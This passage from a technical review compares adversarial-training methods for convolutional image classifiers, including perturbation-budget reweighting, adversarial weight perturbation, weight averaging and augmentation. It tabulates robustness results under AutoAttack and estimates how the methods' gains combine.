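Fakorede and colleagues vary the bound on the input attack instead of multiplying the loss. Their argument starts from a first-order approximation. For an L-infinity attack of size ε,

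$$\mathrm{CE}(x')\;\approx\;\mathrm{CE}(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(x)\|_1$$

where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. An image that the network classifies confidently tends to have a small gradient, so an attack of the usual size raises its loss very little. They conclude that such images need larger attacks to be useful in training.

The proof assumes that an image with a higher loss always has a larger gradient. This is true for a two-class linear classifier. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on how sensitive the scores are around each image, so a high-loss image can have a smaller gradient than a low-loss one. So the theorem describes a tendency that doesn't hold for every pair of images.

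MWPB, the margin-weighted perturbation budget, sets the attack size from the margin d_m between the probability of the true class and the highest probability of any other class on the clean image. SDWPB, the standard-deviation-weighted version, uses the spread d_s of all C class probabilities around that of the true class:

$$\epsilon_i=\tfrac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_m}\quad\text{or}\quad\epsilon_i=\tfrac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_s},\qquad d_s=\sqrt{\tfrac1C\sum_k(p_k-p_y)^2}$$

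For AT on CIFAR-10, α is 0.58 for MWPB and 0.62 for SDWPB. Three images in a three-class problem show the effect.

| Clean probabilities (true class first) | MWPB attack size | SDWPB attack size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 13.6/255 | 12.8/255 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 8.5/255 | 9.3/255 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 6.7/255 | 9.1/255 |

MWPB and SDWPB both give easy images the largest attacks, the reverse of GAIRAT and MAIL. A larger attack raises an easy image's loss and therefore its influence on both v and the update. This fits the finding that small-loss examples are the useful ones for choosing v. MWPB reduces the attack on misclassified images, while SDWPB never goes below 8/255. On ResNet-18, MWPB's attack sizes ranged from about 4.6/255 to 14.1/255.

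Without AWP, MWPB improved AutoAttack accuracy in every test. On WideResNet-34-10, it added 2.2 points to AT, 1.3 to TRADES and 2.7 to MART. With AT on ResNet-18, it added 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on SVHN and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Do larger attacks and AWP add up?

For MWPB, the four networks come out as follows on several tests. The last column gives the corresponding interaction for SDWPB.

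| Test | AT | AWP | MWPB | Both | Interaction | Interaction, SDWPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.21% | 85.36% | 86.85% | 87.61% | +1.61 | +2.35 |
| PGD-20 | 56.12% | 58.04% | 59.18% | 61.56% | +0.46 | +0.61 |
| C&W | 54.95% | 55.92% | 57.36% | 58.54% | +0.21 | +1.08 |
| SPSA | 61.05% | 62.57% | 63.07% | 64.11% | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| AutoAttack | 51.92% | 53.92% | 54.16% | 56.02% | −0.14 | +0.14 |

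Under AutoAttack, MWPB adds 2.24 points without AWP and 2.10 with it, and SDWPB adds 2.16 and 2.30. Both add more on top of AWP than SOVR does. Most interactions under other attacks are also small compared with the separate gains, although SDWPB's is over a point under C&W. On clean images, AWP alone lowers accuracy by 0.85 points, but adding it to MWPB raises accuracy by 0.76.

No positive interaction appeared under AutoAttack, possibly because of the training schedule. Stronger training attacks make robust overfitting worse, and AWP counters that overfitting, so AWP might be expected to help more when the attacks are large. But the large attacks begin only at epoch 81 of 110, just as the learning rate first drops, which leaves little time for overfitting.

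For the first 80 epochs, both rules attack every example at the same size, only 4/255. Fakorede and colleagues tested this warm-up and found that it mainly helps clean accuracy. Removing it from MWPB lowered clean accuracy from 86.85% to 84.39%, but AutoAttack accuracy only from 54.16% to 53.87%. Removing it from SDWPB lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2. They do not describe a run of AWP that uses the warm-up and then equal attack sizes, so it is unknown how much of the combination's lead over AWP comes from the warm-up.

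It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from giving images unequal attacks. Most training images have positive margins, so raising α makes attacks larger on average as well as more unequal. With α = 0.1, the MWPB attack sizes are nearly uniform, all between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, and AT reached 51.67% under AutoAttack, slightly less than without MWPB. The warm-up alone therefore does not make AT more robust, and the improvement to 54.16% must come from larger attacks, more unequal attacks or both.

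SDWPB increases the attack on every image and gives almost the same gain as MWPB, so reducing the attack on hard images seems unnecessary. A run that uses one larger attack size for all images, equal to the average in MWPB, would separate the two explanations. Until someone compares the methods with such a run, the near-zero interactions could mean only that AWP combines well with stronger training attacks.

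The ambiguity is greater with TRADES. At α = 0.1, MWPB raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.06% to 53.76%, about half of its full gain of 1.32 points, even though the attack sizes were almost equal. Fakorede and colleagues also chose α partly by AutoAttack accuracy, which slightly favours these methods. However, MWPB with AT reached at least 53.6% at every value of α from 0.5 to 0.85, so the gain doesn't depend on one exact setting.

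### MAIL and AWP as rivals

Wang and colleagues compare MAIL with AWP and other methods, but they don't combine MAIL and AWP. We can still calculate from their results what the combination would score if the gains added exactly. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | AT | AWP | MAIL | AWP and MAIL, if gains added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.90% | 47.00% | 44.22% | 46.32% |
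| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 48.46% | 53.08% | 47.10% | 51.72% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 46.58% | 47.21% | 41.12% | 41.75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.76% | 25.16% | 22.44% | 22.84% |

MAIL lowers robustness in every row, so if the two effects added exactly, the combination would be less robust than AWP alone. Adding MAIL would help only if the interaction exceeded 0.7 points in the first row, 1.4 in the second, 5.5 in the third and 2.3 in the fourth. The first two thresholds may be too low, because MAIL lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 by more in later experiments with a wider set of comparisons.

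PGD results would lead to the opposite conclusion. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, AT scored 48.91% under PGD-100, AWP 52.63% and MAIL 55.25%. If the two gains added up, the combination would reach 58.97%, over six points more than AWP alone. A four-way test that reported only PGD results could therefore show a large benefit from a combination that is less robust against stronger attacks.

MAIL does better with TRADES. Wang and colleagues found that it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.10% to 50.60% on ResNet-18 and from 53.40% to 53.90% on the wider network. It also raised accuracy by 3.4 points on SVHN and lowered it by 0.1 on CIFAR-100. MAIL with TRADES beats AWP with AT in three of the four settings, but the two differ in both the base method and the method added to it. A four-way test would also need results for TRADES with AWP alone and TRADES with both AWP and MAIL.

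### Which pairs still lack a test?

Kanai and colleagues ran AWP only with AT, TRADES, SOVR and TSOVR. They trained GAIRAT, MAIL, EWAT and MART without it. Fakorede and colleagues compared VIR with GAIRAT, MAIL and MART, but did not include AWP. The separate effects on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack show that some of the missing combinations matter more than others.

| Method | Network | Effect without AWP | Interaction needed to beat AWP alone |
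|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT with AT | WideResNet-32-10 | −8.2 | Above +8.2 |
| GAIRAT with AT | WideResNet-34-10 | −9.6 to −10.1 | Above +9.6 to +10.1 |
| EWAT | WideResNet-34-10 | −0.3 | Above +0.3 |
| VIR with AT | WideResNet-34-10 | +0.04 | Above −0.04 |
| VIR with TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | +1.46 | Above −1.46 |

For VIR with TRADES, the last column refers to beating TRADES-AWP.

GAIRAT is a poor candidate for combining with AWP. To beat AWP alone, the combination would need an interaction about five times as large as MART's, which is the largest measured under AutoAttack in the comparisons above. An interaction somewhat larger than MART's is plausible, because GAIRAT ends in a sharp region of the weight loss landscape, leaving AWP more to flatten. But flattening the landscape would not by itself restore the logit margins of easy images, to which GAIRAT gives almost no example weight.

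EWAT and VIR with AT barely change accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a small interaction with AWP would determine whether adding either method to AWP helps or hurts. The interactions measured for SOVR, MWPB and SDWPB are too uncertain to predict its sign for either method.

VIR with TRADES is the most promising untested pair in the table. It reached 54.55% under AutoAttack, and AWP usually adds 2.7 to 3.1 points to TRADES. If the gains added exactly, the combination would reach between 57.3% and 57.7%, about a point more than TSOVR with AWP. However, much of VIR's gain with TRADES seems to come from a stronger divergence penalty (a larger β) on all images. A useful test would therefore include TRADES-AWP with an equally strong penalty and equal example weights. Without that control, a high score for the combination would show that AWP works well with a larger β, but not whether the example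 weights helped.

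## Do the gains survive extra data, weight averaging and larger models?

AWP's gain under AutoAttack shrinks when something else already limits overfitting. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, it falls to about half a point. On ResNet-18, it falls from 2.2 points to 0.8 when training also averages the model weights over time. The gains from SOVR and VIR hold up better, at 0.5 to 1.6 points with up to 20 million generated images. Neither of those experiments includes AWP, so it is unknown whether the gains from AWP and reweighting would still add with that much data.

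### AWP with extra real images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tests AWP with two ways of using extra data, both on WideResNet-28-10. In the first, the network trains on other images, then fine-tunes on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at a low learning rate. In the second, a network trained without attacks labels 500,000 unlabelled images, which are then combined with CIFAR-10 for adversarial training with the TRADES loss.

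| Test on CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained | With AWP | Gain | Extra unlabelled images | With AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.89% | 88.33% | +0.44 | 89.69% | 88.25% | −1.44 |
| FGSM | 63.27% | 66.34% | +3.07 | 69.60% | 67.94% | −1.66 |
| PGD-20 | 57.37% | 61.40% | +4.03 | 62.60% | 63.73% | +1.13 |
| C&W | 55.95% | 59.28% | +3.33 | 60.47% | 61.62% | +1.15 |
| SPSA | 62.55% | 65.55% | +3.00 | 67.60% | 68.72% | +1.12 |
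| AutoAttack | 54.92% | 57.39% | +2.47 | 59.53% | 60.05% | +0.52 |

With pre-training, AWP's gain is about the same size as without extra data, when it adds 1.4 points to AT and 3.1 to TRADES, and falls between those two figures. Adding the unlabelled images removes most of the gain. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning after pre-training still uses only CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, which the network can overfit, while the unlabelled images make the training set eleven times as large throughout training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) cites a finding by Rebuffi and colleagues that adding 500,000 such images eliminates robust overfitting.

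The remaining half point is also uncertain. With standard deviations just under 0.40 over five runs, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 0.25 points. The 59.53% baseline may come from the public leaderboard, which would slightly favour AWP, as in the TRADES comparison.

AWP's downside is also easier to see here. It lowers accuracy on clean images and under FGSM by about 1.5 points, which suggests that the network is now fitting its training data less well than it could. The experiment used the same γ of 0.005 as the runs without extra data, but a smaller perturbation might work better when there is less overfitting to prevent.

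If the TRADES results on WideResNet-34-10 are used in place of the missing runs without unlabelled images, the interaction between AWP and the unlabelled images is about −2.6 points, meaning their combined gain is that much smaller than the sum of their separate gains. This estimate is rough because the two networks differ by six layers, but it is larger in size than any interaction between AWP and the methods that treat images unequally.

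### Hard images and generated data

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training set. Kanai and colleagues added 1 million of them to CIFAR-10. Fakorede and colleagues added 20 million from a newer diffusion model and trained for 400 epochs. Both used WideResNet-28-10. The last column gives each method's gain without generated data, on WideResNet-34-10.

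| Method | Generated images | Baseline | With the method | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain without generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOVR with AT | 1 million | 59.3% | 60.9% | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| TSOVR with TRADES | 1 million | 60.13% | 60.9% | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| VIR with AT | 20 million | 62.42% | 62.95% | +0.53 | +0.04 |
| VIR with TRADES | 20 million | 63.03% | 64.31% | +1.28 | +1.46 |

None of the four gains clearly shrinks. SOVR's gain is the least precise, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, because the AT baseline varied by 0.9 points between runs. The lack of a clear drop fits Kanai and colleagues' view that SOVR mainly improves the fit to the training images. A larger training set narrows the generalization gap but makes the images harder to fit, so a method that improves the fit should still help.

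The earlier doubts about what the methods do also apply to these runs. TSOVR again applied the one-vs-the-rest loss to every image. VIR with TRADES kept its usual settings, so its 1.28-point gain may again come largely from a stronger penalty on all images. Its lower clean accuracy (89.73%, against 90.33% for TRADES) fits that explanation.

With 20 million images, the gain from VIR with AT falls from 5.4 points to 1.75 under PGD-100 but rises to 0.53 under AutoAttack, several times its standard error. More data therefore removes much of the gain that was specific to PGD. Clean accuracy also rises by 1.1 points.

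### What weight averaging does

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose model weights are a running average of those that training passes through. (It has nothing to do with example weights.) The usual form is an exponential moving average. After each update, with w for the current model weights and w̄ for the average,

$$\bar w\leftarrow d\,\bar w+(1-d)\,w$$

Wu, Wang and Chen set d to 0.995, so an update's influence on the average halves every 138 updates. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 updates at a batch size of 128, so about 86% of the average comes from the latest epoch. Training continues from w as before, and testing uses w̄. Averaging needs one extra stored copy of the network and a little arithmetic, whereas AWP needs another backward pass.

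Weight averaging could provide part of AWP's benefit because both make the result less sensitive to exactly where training stops in a valley of the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight w, the training loss is w², and late updates jump between −0.3 and 0.3. The test loss is (w − 0.1)², so its minimum is slightly shifted, to 0.1. Stopping at one of the two points gives a mean test loss of 0.10, while averaging them gives a weight of 0 and a test loss of 0.01.

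If AWP had already led training to a valley one-tenth as steep, with a loss of 0.1w², averaging out jumps of the same size would reduce the loss by only 0.009. The two methods overlap in this example because averaging finds the middle of a valley, which matters less when the valley is wide.

Weight averaging also reduces robust overfitting. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports results for stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the model weights over the course of training. On PreAct ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 5.5 points between the best and last checkpoints with AT alone, and by 0.3 points with AT and SWA. On WideResNet-34-10, the drops were 5.0 and 1.1 points. SWA also raised accuracy at the best checkpoint, by 0.9 points on PreAct ResNet-18 and 1.6 on WideResNet-34-10. Wu, Wang and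 Chen measured similar gains from their moving average, 1.1 points on ResNet-18 and 1.85 on WideResNet-34-10. The 1.85-point gain is larger than the 1.4 points that AWP added to AT on WideResNet-34-10 in the original AWP experiments.

SWA and AWP are not interchangeable, though. Huang and colleagues found that SWA lowered AT's accuracy under AutoAttack on SVHN from 45.7% to 40.2%, while AWP usually gains more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. SWA also lowered the accuracy of TRADES on WideResNet-34-10 by 1.65 points. On CIFAR-10, these comparisons use an averaged network from the end of training and an early-stopped baseline, so any remaining overfitting counts against SWA. The same may be true on SVHN.

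### AWP and averaging overlap

Huang and colleagues' own method, weighted optimization trajectories (WOT), replaces the fixed average with a learned one. The "reweighting" in their title applies to stretches of training and leaves all examples equal. After epoch 100, WOT saves the model weights every 400 updates. Once it has four stretches, with changes Δw₁ to Δw₄, it goes back to the starting point w and sets

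$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\,\Delta w_i,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le 1$$

WOT chooses the multipliers α_i to minimise the adversarial loss on 1,000 images held out from training. WOT-W uses a single multiplier for each stretch, while WOT-B uses a separate one for each block of the network. The average multiplier falls close to zero later in training, so WOT works partly by rejecting updates that don't help on unseen images. When Huang and colleagues chose the multipliers of WOT-B on training images instead, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.96% to 41.02%.

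The experiments tested all three kinds of averaging with and without AWP, using AT to train a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AT alone reached 47.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, and AT with AWP reached 49.65%.

| Averaging method | Without AWP | With AWP | Its gain without AWP | Its gain with AWP | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 48.61% | 49.39% | +1.18 | −0.26 | −1.44 |
| WOT-W | 48.36% | 49.84% | +0.93 | +0.19 | −0.74 |
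| WOT-B | 48.96% | 50.00% | +1.53 | +0.35 | −1.18 |

All three interactions are negative, whereas those for SOVR and for unequal attack sizes are near zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that WOT has less to improve because AWP already mitigates robust overfitting. Their results for MART fit this explanation, since WOT-B adds 0.5 points to MART but 1.3 to TRADES.

The size of the overlap depends on the AT baseline, for which the same paper gives two values: 47.43% for the early-stopped network in the main comparison and 48.02% for the best checkpoint in the overfitting test. With the higher value, the interactions become −0.85, −0.15 and −0.59. All three remain negative, but only the SWA interaction would still be clearly larger than the likely noise.

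Addepalli and colleagues found the same thing when they added weight averaging to networks that already used TRADES-AWP. With 110 epochs of training, averaging changed accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by −0.2 points with ResNet-18 and +0.2 with WideResNet-34-10. On CIFAR-100 the changes were +0.2 and +0.05. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Averaging therefore adds roughly nothing once AWP is in place. These results can't show whether the effect of averaging depends on AWP, because they don't include TRADES runs without AWP.

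Kanai and colleagues added SOVR to self-ensemble adversarial training, which averages the weights of earlier copies of the network, and accuracy on WideResNet-32-10 rose from 54.9% to 55.5%. This gain is half of what SOVR added to plain AT on a slightly larger network, so the gains from averaging may also overlap with SOVR's, but less completely than with AWP's.

### Softer labels from the averaged network

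Wu, Wang and Chen use the averaged network as a teacher. Their method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), replaces the usual training label, which gives the true class a probability of 1, with a mixture of that label and the averaged network's prediction:

$$\text{label}=\lambda_i\,\bar p(x_i)+(1-\lambda_i)\,y_i$$

Here y_i is the usual label and p̄ is the averaged network's prediction, after ADR has flattened it towards equal probabilities. The share λ rises during training, from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. If the averaged network gives a wrong class the highest probability, ADR reduces that image's share λ_i by the difference between that probability and the true class's. With λ = 0.8 and probabilities of 0.5 for the wrong class and 0.3 for the true one, λ_i falls to 0.6, and the new label gives the true class 0.58 and the wrong one 0.30.

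The next table shows what AWP and ADR add under AutoAttack when every network already uses weight averaging.

| Loss, dataset and network | Averaging only | With AWP | With ADR | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.93% | 50.72% | 50.85% | 51.18% | −0.46 |
| AT, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.97% | 55.01% | 54.10% | 55.26% | +0.12 |
| AT, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 26.27% | 27.36% | 27.51% | 28.50% | −0.10 |
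| AT, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 30.22% | 30.73% | 30.46% | 31.60% | +0.63 |
| AT, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 19.30% | 19.58% | 20.23% | 20.12% | −0.39 |
| AT, Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 22.77% | 23.22% | 23.01% | 23.33% | −0.13 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.10% | 51.25% | 51.28% | 50.59% | −0.84 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.61% | 26.54% | 27.11% | 27.63% | −0.41 |
| TRADES, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.69% | 17.66% | 19.17% | 19.48% | +0.34 |

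AWP adds between 0.3 and 1.1 points to AT with weight averaging. The 0.79-point gain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 nearly matches the 0.78 points that AWP added to SWA in Huang and colleagues' experiment. With TRADES, AWP adds 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing measurable on the other two datasets.

Some of AWP's benefit appears in clean accuracy instead. Adding AWP to weight averaging raised clean accuracy by 3.1 to 5.5 points in three of the six AT rows. This may be because AWP limits overfitting, so the best checkpoint comes later, when the network has had more time to learn clean images. Wu, Wang and Chen give this explanation for a similar rise with ADR.

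The interactions between AWP and ADR average −0.14 points, so the two gains roughly add. The exception is TRADES on CIFAR-10, where adding both AWP and ADR to weight averaging makes the network less robust than averaging alone and gives the lowest clean accuracy of the group. Wu, Wang and Chen point out that TRADES already trains against a softened target, so ADR has less to add. That can't be the whole reason, because ADR did no harm there without AWP. A simpler explanation is that the combined methods regularise the network too much.

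ADR's gains overlap more with those of weight averaging. For AT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the combined gain is 0.65 to 1.0 points smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. This is unsurprising, since ADR already learns from the averaged network's predictions.

### Augmentation adds to both

More varied training images can still improve results when AWP and weight averaging are used together. DAJAT, a method from Addepalli and colleagues, trains on each image with light changes (a shifted crop and a flip) and on versions with stronger changes to colour, contrast or shape. Strong changes alone lower robust accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points, apparently because the attacked images differ too much from those in the test set. DAJAT avoids this by giving the two kinds of image separate batch normalization layers and using only the layers for lightly changed images at test time.

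The fairest baseline for DAJAT is the same group's ACAT, which uses the same short two-step attack and the same AWP but only light augmentation. DAJAT, which uses two strongly augmented versions of each image, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.80% to 51.48% on ResNet-18 and from 55.36% to 56.96% on WideResNet-34-10. The gains were 1.2 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 points on Imagenette. Because all of these networks use AWP, the experiment doesn't show whether AWP's own gain shrinks as the images become more varied.

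AWP and weight averaging may not fully prevent overfitting in longer runs. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, TRADES-AWP with averaging scored 29.59% after 110 epochs but 28.68% in the 200-epoch comparison, where DAJAT reached 31.85%.

Wu, Wang and Chen also added 1 million generated images to their CIFAR-100 training, apparently while still using AWP, weight averaging and ADR. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 28.50% to 29.59% on the smaller network and from 31.60% to 32.19% on the larger one. The new runs also changed the activation function and the training schedule, so the effect of the images alone may be smaller or larger than these gains.

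### Larger networks and the leaderboards

Network size has no consistent effect on AWP's gain in these experiments. With weight averaging already in use, AWP improves AT slightly more on WideResNet-34-10 than on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but only half as much for CIFAR-100. SOVR's gain over AT is similar on the two networks. WideResNet-34-10 is the largest network in any of these comparisons, so the effect of either method on much larger networks is untested here.

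Several leading entries on the public robustness rankings have nevertheless used AWP. In 2020, it took first place on AutoAttack's leaderboard both with and without extra data. In 2022, DAJAT outperformed every CIFAR-100 entry with the same architecture on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, including entries that used extra data. In 2023, ADR's best network scored 31.60% on CIFAR-100, above the 31.30% that the ADR paper lists for DAJAT but below the 31.85% from DAJAT's longer run. Both DAJAT and ADR combine AWP with weight averaging, and neither weights training examples unequally.

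VIR with TRADES and 20 million generated images has the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 among the experiments here, at 64.31%. It uses reweighting but not AWP. TRADES scored 63.03% with the same images and no reweighting, so data accounts for far more of the result than reweighting does. These rankings date from 2020 to 2023 and do not show which methods lead in 2026.

The combination experiments also do not include full ImageNet; the closest datasets they use are Imagenette and Tiny ImageNet. All their networks are convolutional, so the results may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.
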